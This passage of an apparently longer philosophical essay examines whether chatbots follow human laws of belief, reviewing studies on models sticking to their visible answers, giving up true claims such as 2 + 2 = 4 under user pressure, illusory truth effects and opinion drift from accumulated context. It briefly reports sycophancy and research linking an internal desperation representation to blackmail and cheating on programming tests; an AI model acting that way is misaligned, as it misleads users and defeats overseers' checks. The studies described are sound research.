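Kumaran and colleagues asked models about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They recorded each model's answer and calculated its confidence from the token probabilities. Then they gave the model advice from a second, fictitious model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. The original model then answered again.

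In half of the trials, the researchers showed the model its first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When that answer was visible and the adviser didn't disagree, the model never changed it.

Seeing the answer again gave the model no new information about the city, because the same weights had produced it from the same question. The bias also disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to a different model. So at least some models treat an answer differently when it is attributed to them.

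This looks like Brehm's finding that people think better of an item once they have chosen it. The evidence here is in one way more convincing, because it avoids Chen and Risen's objection that the choice in Brehm's experiment itself revealed which item a person already preferred. The researchers compared the same model on the same questions, with and without a reminder of what it had said, which isn't possible with people because they remember their answers. The cause may still be different from the cause in people. Most speakers in a model's training text stick to what they said a moment ago, so a model might learn to do the same without any discomfort at the thought of being wrong.

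The model reacted to disagreement in a way that fits the human profile less well. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident in its answer and an adviser with an accuracy of 70 per cent disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to:

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.63

If the adviser agrees, it should rise to:

(0.80 × 0.70) / (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 0.90

So even an ideal reasoner should sometimes respond more strongly to disagreement than to agreement. But Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave disagreement more weight, relative to agreement, than Bayes' theorem can justify.

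A person defending a belief would be expected to welcome an adviser who agreed and find fault with one who didn't. The models instead gave too much weight to criticism, though they also clung to their answers when they could see them. The experiment alone doesn't support a conclusion about whether chatbots follow the human laws, since the stubbornness could be cited as evidence that they do and the oversensitivity as evidence that they don't. It does show that a model can respond irrationally to contradiction in a way that doesn't match the belief profile.

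### Five things that everybody knows

A sensible person would readily give up a guess about an obscure fact, such as a city's latitude. It would be more surprising if a chatbot gave up a claim that much of its other knowledge depends on. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tested five such claims: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true and that the Moon landings happened.

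Sokol and colleagues wanted to know whether models have core beliefs, meaning beliefs that many others depend on. These aren't necessarily the beliefs people are surest of. Ana may be completely certain that she had toast for breakfast, but if she were wrong, few of her other beliefs would have to change. If 2 + 2 weren't 4, she would have to rethink everything she has ever counted. The researchers admit that their claim about Madrid is the least central of the five they used, and that a claim that ought to be central may not be central in a particular model.

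They appealed to friendship and trust, questioned whether a language model can know anything, used small points the model had already conceded, and criticised how it argued, but they gave the models no evidence against any of the claims. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment, but not if it only admitted that it wasn't certain or discussed the claim as a hypothetical.

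| | Models from October 2025 | Models from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat, DeepSeek Reasoner (V2) | DeepSeek Chat, DeepSeek Reasoner (V3) |
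| Appeals to friendship and trust | Enough to make all eight give way | Some models resisted |
| Result | All gave way, typically within 3 to 8 turns | All gave way eventually, some only after further kinds of pressure |

The newer models sometimes pointed out that the user was trying to trap them in a contradiction, and some maintained their claims even when the user threatened to end the conversation. Those that resisted longest usually conceded in steps. They first agreed with a general point about knowledge, such as that their confidence only reflects their training, and later agreed that it applied to their claims about the Earth or arithmetic.

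Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these claims as positions to defend with arguments, and kept them only as long as they could answer objections. The researchers expect people to act differently. If a clever stranger argued that the Earth was flat, Ana might admit she couldn't answer him and still think it was round.

The result supports the sceptic less than it seems to. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of five conversations. If a model gave way in one conversation out of ten, the chance of seeing this at least once in five independent tries would be:

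1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A fairly steady model could therefore easily end up in the same category as one that always gives way. The researchers say they didn't measure how often models gave way, and their summary doesn't separate models that endorsed a falsehood from those that only suspended judgment. Suspending judgment after a long argument about the limits of knowledge isn't obviously a failure, and some philosophers have done the same.

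The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the procedure. According to its methods section, each conversation ended as soon as the model gave in. According to a figure caption, every conversation lasted 20 turns, and some models returned to the truth after giving in. If they did, they may have been temporarily humouring the user rather than changing their minds.

Without a comparison with people, we don't know how many humans would hold out for 20 turns. Sokol and colleagues point out that when the models gave way, they never kept the claim while conceding the argument. But this is true by definition, because a model that kept the claim wouldn't have counted as giving way. It would be more informative to know how often models conceded the argument but kept the claim in the other conversations, and whether people do so more often.

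Using this study as evidence against chatbot belief raises another difficulty. According to the law about relieving discomfort, people make whichever change is easiest. When a man tells Ana that the Earth is flat, the easiest response for her is to decide that he is a crank. For a chatbot trained to be agreeable, the easiest response may be to agree. A chatbot that gives way could therefore lack the belief, or it could be following the human law in unusual circumstances. We could tell which only by finding out whether something like discomfort caused the change.

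### Sycophancy and evidence

Developers can influence how easily a model gives way. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Sokol and colleagues, found that sycophancy is widespread, probably because the people who rated answers during fine-tuning preferred agreeable ones. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic tested its 4.5 models for sycophancy over several turns. This may be why the February models gave way less easily, though Sokol and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

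For a functionalist, the origin of a state is irrelevant, so stubbornness can count even if a company added it by training. Sokol and colleagues suggest looking instead at how far the stubbornness extends. If a model resists only the kinds of pressure it met in training, it has probably learned a narrow rule about arguing with users. If it also resists new kinds, and does so for claims nobody trained it to defend, the explanation is more likely to involve its attitude to the claims.

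Sycophancy also makes it hard to tell whether a model is responding to evidence. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tried to separate the two by varying who contradicted the model and how good the evidence was. Four models first rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then read a counterclaim that it had written earlier, now attributed to one of four sources, which ranged in authority from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The supposed evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

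They measured each model's response with what they call trust elasticity:

TE = (points moved towards the counterclaim) / (authority × evidence)

Authority and evidence are each scored from 1 to 4. A model that moved one point in response to a pilot study mentioned on Reddit would have a trust elasticity of 1. If it moved one point in response to a large trial reported by the World Health Organization, its trust elasticity would be 1/16. A high average therefore suggests that weak evidence easily moves the model, but not necessarily that the model moves far. A negative value would mean the model moved away from the counterclaim.

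| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Claims that allow no exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The models moved least on the clearly false claims, where the counterclaim was usually absurd. They moved more on the other claims, which contained some truth but went too far, roughly as a sensible reader would. When the evidence was weak, the models moved further if the source was more authoritative. This could also be sensible, because the World Health Organization is less likely than a stranger to pass on a worthless study.

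Qi and Lerman found no consistent backfire effect. In this respect the models resembled the people in Wood and Porter's experiments more than the believers in *When Prophecy Fails*. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's law of polarisation applies only to extremely strong beliefs, and nobody knows which of a chatbot's attitudes would qualify.

Qi and Lerman describe all of this as cognitive dissonance, but they use the term only for a conflict between a model's earlier output and the text it is then given. They also looked inside two of the models for signs of uncertainty. In Llama, larger changes in uncertainty went with larger changes of opinion (r = 0.19). In Qwen, opinions changed more when the model's stated confidence was higher than its token probabilities suggested (r = 0.18). Each correlation accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation, and neither shows what caused what.

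People can be uncertain without feeling discomfort. Ana, for instance, can be unsure whether a shop is open and not mind. This is also a problem for tests that rely on what a model writes. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025), for example, proposes looking for hedging, excessive justification and sudden changes of position when a model is given contradictory prompts. A chatbot might do all of these because it is uncertain, or because the question is hard. To find dissonance, researchers need evidence of a state that functions like discomfort.

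### Something like distress

Some chatbots write as if they were upset. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), researchers put models under pressure over several turns and rated their answers for frustration. The average rating for Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. Its answers reached 5 or more, which the researchers counted as high negative emotion, in over 70 per cent of the eight-turn conversations. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1 per cent. Google's Gemini Flash also fell into spirals of self-criticism.

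If contradiction had to produce distress in anything that has beliefs, the difference between model families would mean that Gemma has beliefs and most other chatbots don't. That seems absurd given how similarly they answer ordinary questions. A psychofunctionalist could reply that the other models are in the same state but have learned not to write about it. That is possible, but we can't confirm it from their written answers. Gemma might equally have learned to write like an unhappy person without being in any state that affects what it does next.

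Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found representations of emotion concepts such as happiness, calm and desperation. A model needs some representation of desperation to write about a desperate character, so this is unsurprising by itself. More importantly, they found that these representations affect the model's behaviour. According to *The geometry of yes*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, the researchers could change what the model did by strengthening or weakening these representations. They linked the representation of desperation to blackmail and to cheating on programming tests.

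That state is closer to what the psychofunctional theory requires than a chatbot's remark that it feels bad, because it is inside the model, it has effects, and researchers can measure it without relying on the model's self-reports. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us anything about biological brains. But a psychofunctionalist needs them only to play the same role as in brains, not to work the same way.

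In dissonance theory, an unpleasant state makes people change their minds, but the representations so far linked to sycophancy in Claude are positive ones, such as loving, happy and calm. Weakening them made the model less sycophantic, but also harsher. The post also cites Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A chatbot that gives in to a user may therefore be more like someone agreeing with a friend to keep things pleasant than someone escaping an uncomfortable thought. This would also fit Sokol's study, in which appeals to friendship worked on the older models, although those were different models and nobody examined their internal states.

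The laws about discomfort require contradiction to produce a state of discomfort, which must then change what the model accepts and subside once the conflict is gone. None of the studies described here shows the whole sequence. Lehr and colleagues found a change of opinion but measured no internal state. *Gemma Needs Help* found that pressure leads to distressed language, which may or may not come from a state that affects the model's claims. Sofroniew and colleagues found states that affect behaviour such as cheating on a test, but cheating isn't a change in what the model accepts as true.

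Researchers could combine these methods to look for the sequence. They would contradict something a model has firmly asserted and record its representation of distress or another unpleasant emotion. In a second copy of the conversation, they would weaken that representation to see whether the reply changed. In a third, they would tell the model that the person contradicting it had misread the question, and check whether the representation faded.

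The last step may be hard to interpret. When Ana resolves a conflict, she can stop thinking about it. A chatbot's context window still contains the contradiction after the model has changed its answer, and the model processes it again every time it writes a word. Continued distress might mean that changing the answer brought no relief, or only that the model was still processing the words that caused the distress.

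## Repetition, rehearsal and the passage of time

Three laws on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's list describe what happens to a belief that nobody disputes. It grows stronger with time, stronger still with repetition, and easier to recall with use. Experiments can easily mix up four different things that might happen to Ana's belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain:

- She hears the claim again, perhaps on the radio.
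- She thinks about it again without learning anything new.
- She leaves it alone for a year.
- "Madrid" comes to mind faster than it used to, whether or not she is any surer of it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum write that repeatedly "tokening" a belief, which means having the thought again, makes it stronger. Their law about repetition therefore covers both hearing a claim and thinking it, but psychologists have mostly tested hearing and reading.

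### Hearing a claim again

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true or false. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared every time. *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives as examples the true statement that a man jailed for drunkenness in Malaysia has his wife jailed with him, and the false statement that only technically advanced societies have divorce. The students grew more confident in the repeated statements, true and false alike, but not in the others.

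Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The truth is illusory because hearing the same source again adds no evidence. Suppose Ana has no idea whether a claim is true, and a friend who is right 80 per cent of the time tells her that it is. Her confidence should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If he tells her twice more, it should stay at 0.8. But if two other people, equally reliable and independent of him, say the same thing, it should rise to:

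0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.98

Someone who becomes surer each time the same friend speaks is treating one witness a little like several.

The effect is real but modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect size as g = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where g means much the same as d. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect. The estimate includes a correction for unpublished studies that failed to find the effect. This correction was needed because an earlier review had found that 96 per cent of studies reported a significant effect.

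What people do when they first meet a statement makes a large difference:

| At the first meeting | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People only read or hear the statement | 0.47 |
| They do something unrelated, such as rating how interesting it is | 0.42 |
| They judge whether it is true | 0.10 |
| Something indicates that it is false | −0.18 |

The negative number means people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. These averages come from different sets of studies, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to the gap. They still suggest that repetition does little to make a claim seem truer once people have stopped to evaluate it, and that doubts about a claim can last beyond the first time people see it. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, although only five of the results involved them. Telling people afterwards which statements were false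 worked much better.

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that anyone came to believe the statement. Someone who knows that cheetahs are faster and moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" contributes to the effect but still rejects the claim.

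### The flattening curve

Most experiments repeat a statement three times at most. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, went much further. In their second experiment, 57 people rated how interesting they found trivia such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and saw some of the statements up to 27 times. A week later, they rated how truthful these statements and some new ones were, from 1 to 6:

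| Times seen the week before | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

Seeing a statement once produced half of the total rise, and beyond nine times the differences were too small to be reliable. Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve, which keeps rising but ever more slowly, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. If n is the number of times people saw a statement, a curve of this kind drawn through the five averages is roughly:

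rating ≈ 3.84 + 0.33 × ln(n + 1)

According to this curve, the first viewing should add only 0.23 points, but it added 0.62. So the gains shrink even faster than the formula implies.

If Ana has met the claim about Madrid a thousand times, the formula predicts that one more repetition will add about 0.0003 of a point, which no experiment could detect. Hassan and Barber's participants started near the middle of the scale, with no settled view about giraffes. Their results are good evidence that repetition helps people accept unfamiliar claims, but they don't show that it strengthens beliefs people already hold.

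Repetition can also backfire if it looks deliberate. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview stated between one and seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. Repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, and this suspicion lowered their belief.

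### Stronger belief or easier reading?

Most psychologists explain the illusory truth effect by processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. They do the same when the ease has another source. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that people are more inclined to accept a claim printed in an easy-to-read colour contrast.

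This habit can be reasonable. People tend to choose reliable newspapers and trustworthy friends, so, as *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out, a claim they have met before may well be more likely to be true than a new one. The habit misleads them when an advertiser or an experimenter is the one repeating the claim.

Fluency is a problem for the psychofunctional theory because it would explain the ratings without any change in belief. A man might read that the capybara is the largest marsupial, form no opinion, and a week later rate the statement as fairly true because repetition has made it easier to process. His rating would then give the law about strength no separate support. Ye and colleagues also mention research in which the effect reversed after people learned to associate fluency with falsehood. That would be surprising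 if each repetition simply made a belief stronger.

In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) looked for evidence that fluency couldn't explain. They argue that a truth rating is only one sign of belief, because someone who believes a claim also accepts what follows from it and doubts what conflicts with it. One of their false statements was that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Anyone who believed this should be less willing to accept the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. To see the conflict, people have to work out that Columbia had a crew who would have died, and that 2003 came after 1986. Fluency might raise the rating of a similar-sounding statement, but it is hard to see how it could lower the rating of the Columbia statement.

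In three preregistered experiments with 1,020 people, Mikell and Powell found that reading a statement affected how people later rated its implications, including distant ones. An earlier experiment by Unkelbach and Rom supports their reasoning. People gave lower truth ratings to contradictions of statements they had read than to new statements, yet they responded to the contradictions faster, so difficulty in processing can't explain the lower ratings.

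This is the best evidence that mere exposure can change what people believe and not only how a sentence seems to them. But it concerns how people acquire new beliefs. To test whether repetition strengthens an old one, an experimenter would have to repeat something people already accept and see whether they then draw bolder conclusions from it or bet more money on it. People would need to hold the claim with only moderate confidence, because they can't become much surer of something they are already nearly certain of, such as the claim about Madrid.

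The law about accessibility doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't concern how strongly anyone believes anything. If Ana is quicker to name Madrid as Spain's capital after a week of planning a trip there, that is enough to support the law. But getting faster with practice isn't unique to belief.

### Thinking it over

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite 1978 work by the psychologist Abraham Tesser to support the claim that thinking alone strengthens a belief. They apply this claim to a cult member who becomes more devoted simply by thinking that her cult is good, and to people who build their self-esteem by telling themselves that they are good.

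Thinking about a claim usually involves more than repeating it. Suppose Ana is 70 per cent sure that a new café will succeed. As she thinks it over, she might remember how busy the street is and become 90 per cent sure, or remember the high rent and drop to 50. If she is equally likely to think of either, then on average she will end up where she began:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70

A fair-minded person therefore can't expect to become surer of her view just by thinking about it. If people reliably do, they are probably looking for reasons on only one side. Such a search needs an initial leaning to guide it and enough knowledge to supply the reasons. Someone who has never heard of twyrins has only the sentence itself to think about, and there isn't much to think about in Madrid being a capital.

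The cult member meets both conditions, and if she became more devoted, she might have been persuaded by her own one-sided arguments. That would not support the idea that having a thought strengthens it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking some people to think freely about a claim and others to repeat it silently while doing sums, which would leave them little chance to think of reasons. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's law predicts that both groups will become surer of the claim.

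### Leaving a claim alone

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the "sleeper effect" to support the law that beliefs grow stronger when left alone. In their example, someone reads in the *New York Post* that Barack Obama is a Muslim and rejects the claim because of where it appeared. Over time, the reader stops connecting the claim with the newspaper and finds it more convincing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2004 meta-analysis of the effect by Kumkale and Albarracín.

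The effect can happen only if the claim had some appeal but distrust of the source made the person less willing to believe it. The person must then remember the claim after forgetting where it came from, or at least after they stop connecting the two. If they forget both together, their belief in the claim cannot grow.

A narrowing gap between two groups can also be mistaken for the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who read a claim in a trusted newspaper rate it 70 out of 100, while people who read it in a distrusted one rate it 40. A month later, the first group rates it 50 and the second still rates it 40. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, but neither group has become more convinced. The law requires the second group's rating to rise above 40.

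Even if the sleeper effect is real, it would support only a small part of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's law. It shows how a claim that someone rejected might regain credibility once the reason for rejecting it fades. The law is supposed to cover Ana's belief about Madrid too, but she never rejected that claim, so the sleeper effect gives no reason to think that the law covers it.

The illusory truth effect suggests that the opposite may happen for ordinary claims. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had people sort trivia statements by topic, then rate the truth of repeated and new statements immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. They preregistered their plan and analysed data from 567 people. Over the whole study, repeated statements averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14. The difference shrank over time but was still present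 after a month.

Henderson and colleagues explain that theories of the effect make different predictions about how it changes over time. If people rely on fluency, the advantage should fade as the memory of the first reading fades. If they forget where they read a statement and assume it came from somewhere reliable, the advantage should grow, much as in the sleeper effect. The results fit the fluency account better, and they are what one would expect if unused claims gradually lose their influence. They come from a larger and more careful test than most in this field, but they don't refute the sleeper effect, because nothing had led the participants to distrust the statements.

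A psychofunctionalist could fairly reply that people in the study never really believed the trivia, so the study can't show what happens to beliefs. But that reply leaves almost no evidence for or against the law. Of the three laws, this is the one we have least reason to expect a chatbot to follow.

### How training adds up repetitions

A training update makes the next word in a text more probable, and it pushes less hard the more the model already expects that word. A simplified calculation shows what this does over many repetitions. Let P be the probability of "Barcelona" after "The capital of Spain is", and suppose that each false sentence raises the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), by 0.1 × (1 − P). Starting from 0.001, the probability changes like this:

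| False sentences | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P("Barcelona") | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Hassan and Barber's participants changed most after the first exposure, but they began with no view, whereas this imaginary model strongly favours Madrid at the start. If it began at 0.5, its gains would also shrink from the start. Real training is much messier, since one text can change weights that the model also uses for others, and true sentences about Madrid would keep raising the probability of "Madrid". Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to implant a false claim.

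The training calculation does not include who wrote a sentence. A sentence copied a hundred times from one web page therefore changes the weights about as much as the same sentence written by a hundred independent authors, although the copies are much weaker evidence. In this respect, training resembles a person who hears one friend repeat a claim and counts that friend as several witnesses.

Models can also express high confidence in incorrect information that was common in their training data. *CogBias* (2026) cites 2023 work by McKenna and colleagues on these "knowledge illusions" and compares them to the illusory truth effect. The comparison is reasonable for the outcome, but fluency plays no obvious part in models. A person notices that a sentence is easy to read and infers that it is true, while training directly changes what the model is likely to write.

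It is also hard to work out which law the model would be following. In people, a belief's strength and its accessibility can vary independently, but researchers often use the probability a model assigns to "Barcelona" to measure both how confident it is and how readily it produces the word. To separate the two, an experimenter could compare an open question ("What is the capital of Spain?") with one that supplies the answer ("Is Barcelona the capital of Spain?"). If repetition made the model produce "Barcelona" more often but didn't make it more likely to say yes to the second question, the claim would have become more accessible but not more strongly held. Tasks that depend on the claim, like Tian and Rizoiu's card game, would be a better test.

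### Hearing it again in a conversation

When a user repeats a claim during a conversation, any effect has to come from the context window. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), Lewis Griffin and colleagues ran an early test on text-davinci-003, a since-retired OpenAI model. They adapted the experiment on students and had the model rate how interesting, important and positive the statements were, as well as how true. Repetition significantly raised only the truth ratings. If it had raised them all, the model might have just been favouring whatever was familiar, which psychologists call a mere exposure effect.

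Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tried the same statements on four newer but fairly small models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. The model could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference between repeated and new statements:

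| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Bouleimen and colleagues count only Gemma as showing a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's result to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama showed a small effect on truth ratings, and they detected none in GPT-5-nano. A psychofunctionalist who took this as a test of belief would have to say that Gemma follows the law and GPT-5-nano doesn't, though both can answer ordinary questions about what is true.

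The verdict on Qwen is open to question. Its truth ratings rose as much as Gemma's. Repetition also affected its other ratings, but that doesn't show that the truth ratings were insincere, since a person who hears a claim five times might both believe it more and think it more important.

Gemma's effect also looks odd next to the human one. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a statement's rating after repetition, r′, from its rating when new, r:

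r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

For Gemma's truth ratings at the higher of two randomness settings, the offset was 0.87 and the tilt −0.37. Repetition therefore raised the ratings of dubious statements most. A statement the model would otherwise rate 2 gained about 1.6 points, while one it would rate 6 gained only 0.1. Ye and colleagues report that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible claims seem truer to people, although some experiments have found that it does.

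Two features of the design make the results hard to compare with the human law. Each statement appeared either five times or not at all before the rating, so the experiment can't show whether five appearances had more effect than one, or whether the effect levels off as it does in people. The model might also have shared the repeated post or written approving comments about it. Its later rating could then reflect a tendency to agree with its own earlier words, much as Kumaran and colleagues found that models tended to keep answers they could see. Replacing the model's replies with neutral ones would remove this influence.

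About a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between the conversations, such as which other posts the model had seen, and another quarter came from differences between the statements. The choice of model, the kind of rating and repetition together explained only 6.4 per cent.

Other studies repeatedly give a model false information that conflicts with what it learned in training. Bouleimen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Fastowski and Kasneci in which this repetition quickly reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o lost little accuracy. Repetition could also make a model less certain of its answers. This differs from the illusory truth effect, in which the repeated claim itself should come to seem truer. For example, a model might become less confident that Madrid is the capital of Spain without becoming more confident that Barcelona is.

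### When a model goes over its own answer

The closest thing to rehearsal in a chatbot is the reasoning text that many models write before they reply. Smolin and Wilder's experiment showed that this text can change an answer, but the human law makes the more specific prediction that going over a claim makes the model surer of it.

An experimenter could base a test on the arithmetic about the café. She would ask a model several hundred questions and record its answers and its confidence before it reasons. Then she would let it reason without new information and ask how confident it is in the *original* answers. If 70 per cent of those answers were right, its average confidence in them should be about 0.70 both times. Reasoning would reveal some mistakes and confirm other answers, but the changes in confidence should cancel out. A rise to 0.85 would look like the effect of mere thought.

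She shouldn't use the model's confidence in its final answers instead, because good reasoning ought to increase that confidence by replacing wrong answers with right ones. She should also include a condition in which the model writes the same amount about an unrelated topic, in case any long text makes its later answers more confident.

### Drift over a long conversation

As a model's context window fills with reading, notes and conversation in ordinary use, its opinions may change. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured this by asking models the same questions before and after a task. Some tasks were arguments with another model, in which GPT-5 changed its stated view in over half of the cases. In other tasks, which involved no attempt to persuade, the models read long political texts or researched political topics online,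 then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control.

| Model | Changed its answer after reading | Changed its answer after research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Research may have changed the models less because the research software mostly gave them short excerpts and summaries. The models chose actions that implied a political stance, and these choices often changed too, though not always by the same amount.

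The percentage of answers that changed is hard to interpret alone. If a model supports gun control in 80 per cent of runs, two separate answers will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if nothing happens in between. The direction of the changes is better evidence that reading caused them, because the models' stated views consistently moved towards the politics of the text they read.

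To find out whether the models were responding to arguments or just to a mass of text with a certain outlook, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each survey question and repeated the test. Grok 4 still changed its answer 90 per cent of the time after reading conservative texts with the 200 most relevant sentences missing, the same as with the full texts. DeepSeek's rate fell from 16.7 to 6.7 per cent. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than particular information in it.

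That fits Grok better than DeepSeek, and the test was small. With three conservative texts and ten questions, DeepSeek's fall amounts to three answers out of thirty. The relevant sentences were selected by a program for their similarity in meaning to the question, but a chapter on the dangers of strong government might contain a good argument against gun control without mentioning guns. Some of the change may therefore have been reasonable inference from the remaining text.

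This drift isn't a clear case of any of the human laws. The models read new material rather than one repeated claim, and their opinions weren't left undisturbed. For conservative texts, the changes generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but longer texts also contain more arguments. Testing the law about repetition would require comparing 80,000 tokens of varied text with the same 5,000 tokens repeated sixteen times.

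Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately afterwards and left it to later research to establish how long they last.

### Time without change

"Fade" can't mean for a chatbot quite what it means for a person. A model's probability for an answer depends on two things, the text in the context window and the weights:

P(answer | text, weights)

The formula has no term for time. If Ana leaves a conversation and returns a year later to the same model and the same text, the probabilities will be unchanged. The law about beliefs left alone therefore fails for an idle model, whatever the result of the experiment in people.

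Changing the subject adds text to the context window, which might weaken or strengthen an earlier claim's influence. But it doesn't reproduce the sleeper effect. If a user has pasted in a story from an unreliable newspaper, the newspaper's name stays in the window beside the story. The model may attend to the name less as the conversation goes on, but it hasn't lost that information the way a person has when she remembers the story but not where she read it.

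Saved memory could produce something closer to the sleeper effect. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a tabloid story claiming that the tap water in Leeds is unsafe, and the chatbot rejects it. The software then saves a note saying "User is concerned about unsafe tap water in Leeds". In a later conversation, the model reads the note, which doesn't mention the tabloid, and advises the user to buy bottled water. The model still has the claim but no longer has the reason for rejecting it. However, this change happened when the software wrote the note, not through the passage of time, so the model would give the same advice after ten seconds as after a year.

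Notes could also imitate the law about accessibility. If the software favours notes it has retrieved often, each retrieval makes the next one more likely. Whether the chatbot would then have a more accessible belief depends partly on whether the notes are part of the believer or more like a diary it consults.

Continued training would change more, because it alters the weights. If a company trained the next version of a model on conversations in which the current one had said "Madrid", using the claim would strengthen it, roughly in line with the human law about repetition. Claims would strengthen in steps, with each round of training, and only if they appeared in the training texts.

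Continued training would also allow a proper test of the sleeper effect. An experimenter could first train a model to distrust a source, then train it on a claim from that source until it could repeat the claim but gave it little credence. She would then train it on texts that mention neither the source nor the claim, testing it at intervals. If the model's distrust faded faster than its memory of the claim, its credence in the claim should rise without new evidence. She should also train a copy on the same claim from a source it trusts, to check that the later texts don't raise its credence in everything. A rise confined to the distrusted claim would be better evidence of a human pattern than any effect of repetition, because a system that merely learns what its texts contain wouldn't be expected to become surer of a claim they no longer mention.

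## Inference and inconsistent stores of belief

A chatbot could fail the law about time and still infer one claim from another. If a user says she is flying to the capital of Spain, the chatbot can tell her how to get from the airport to the Prado by combining her remark with what it has learned about Madrid. This readiness to combine claims is called inferential promiscuity, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think it is as strong a candidate as any for being part of what belief is. In their example, someone who believes that tigers are striped and that a certain animal is a tiger needs nothing more to conclude that the animal is striped.

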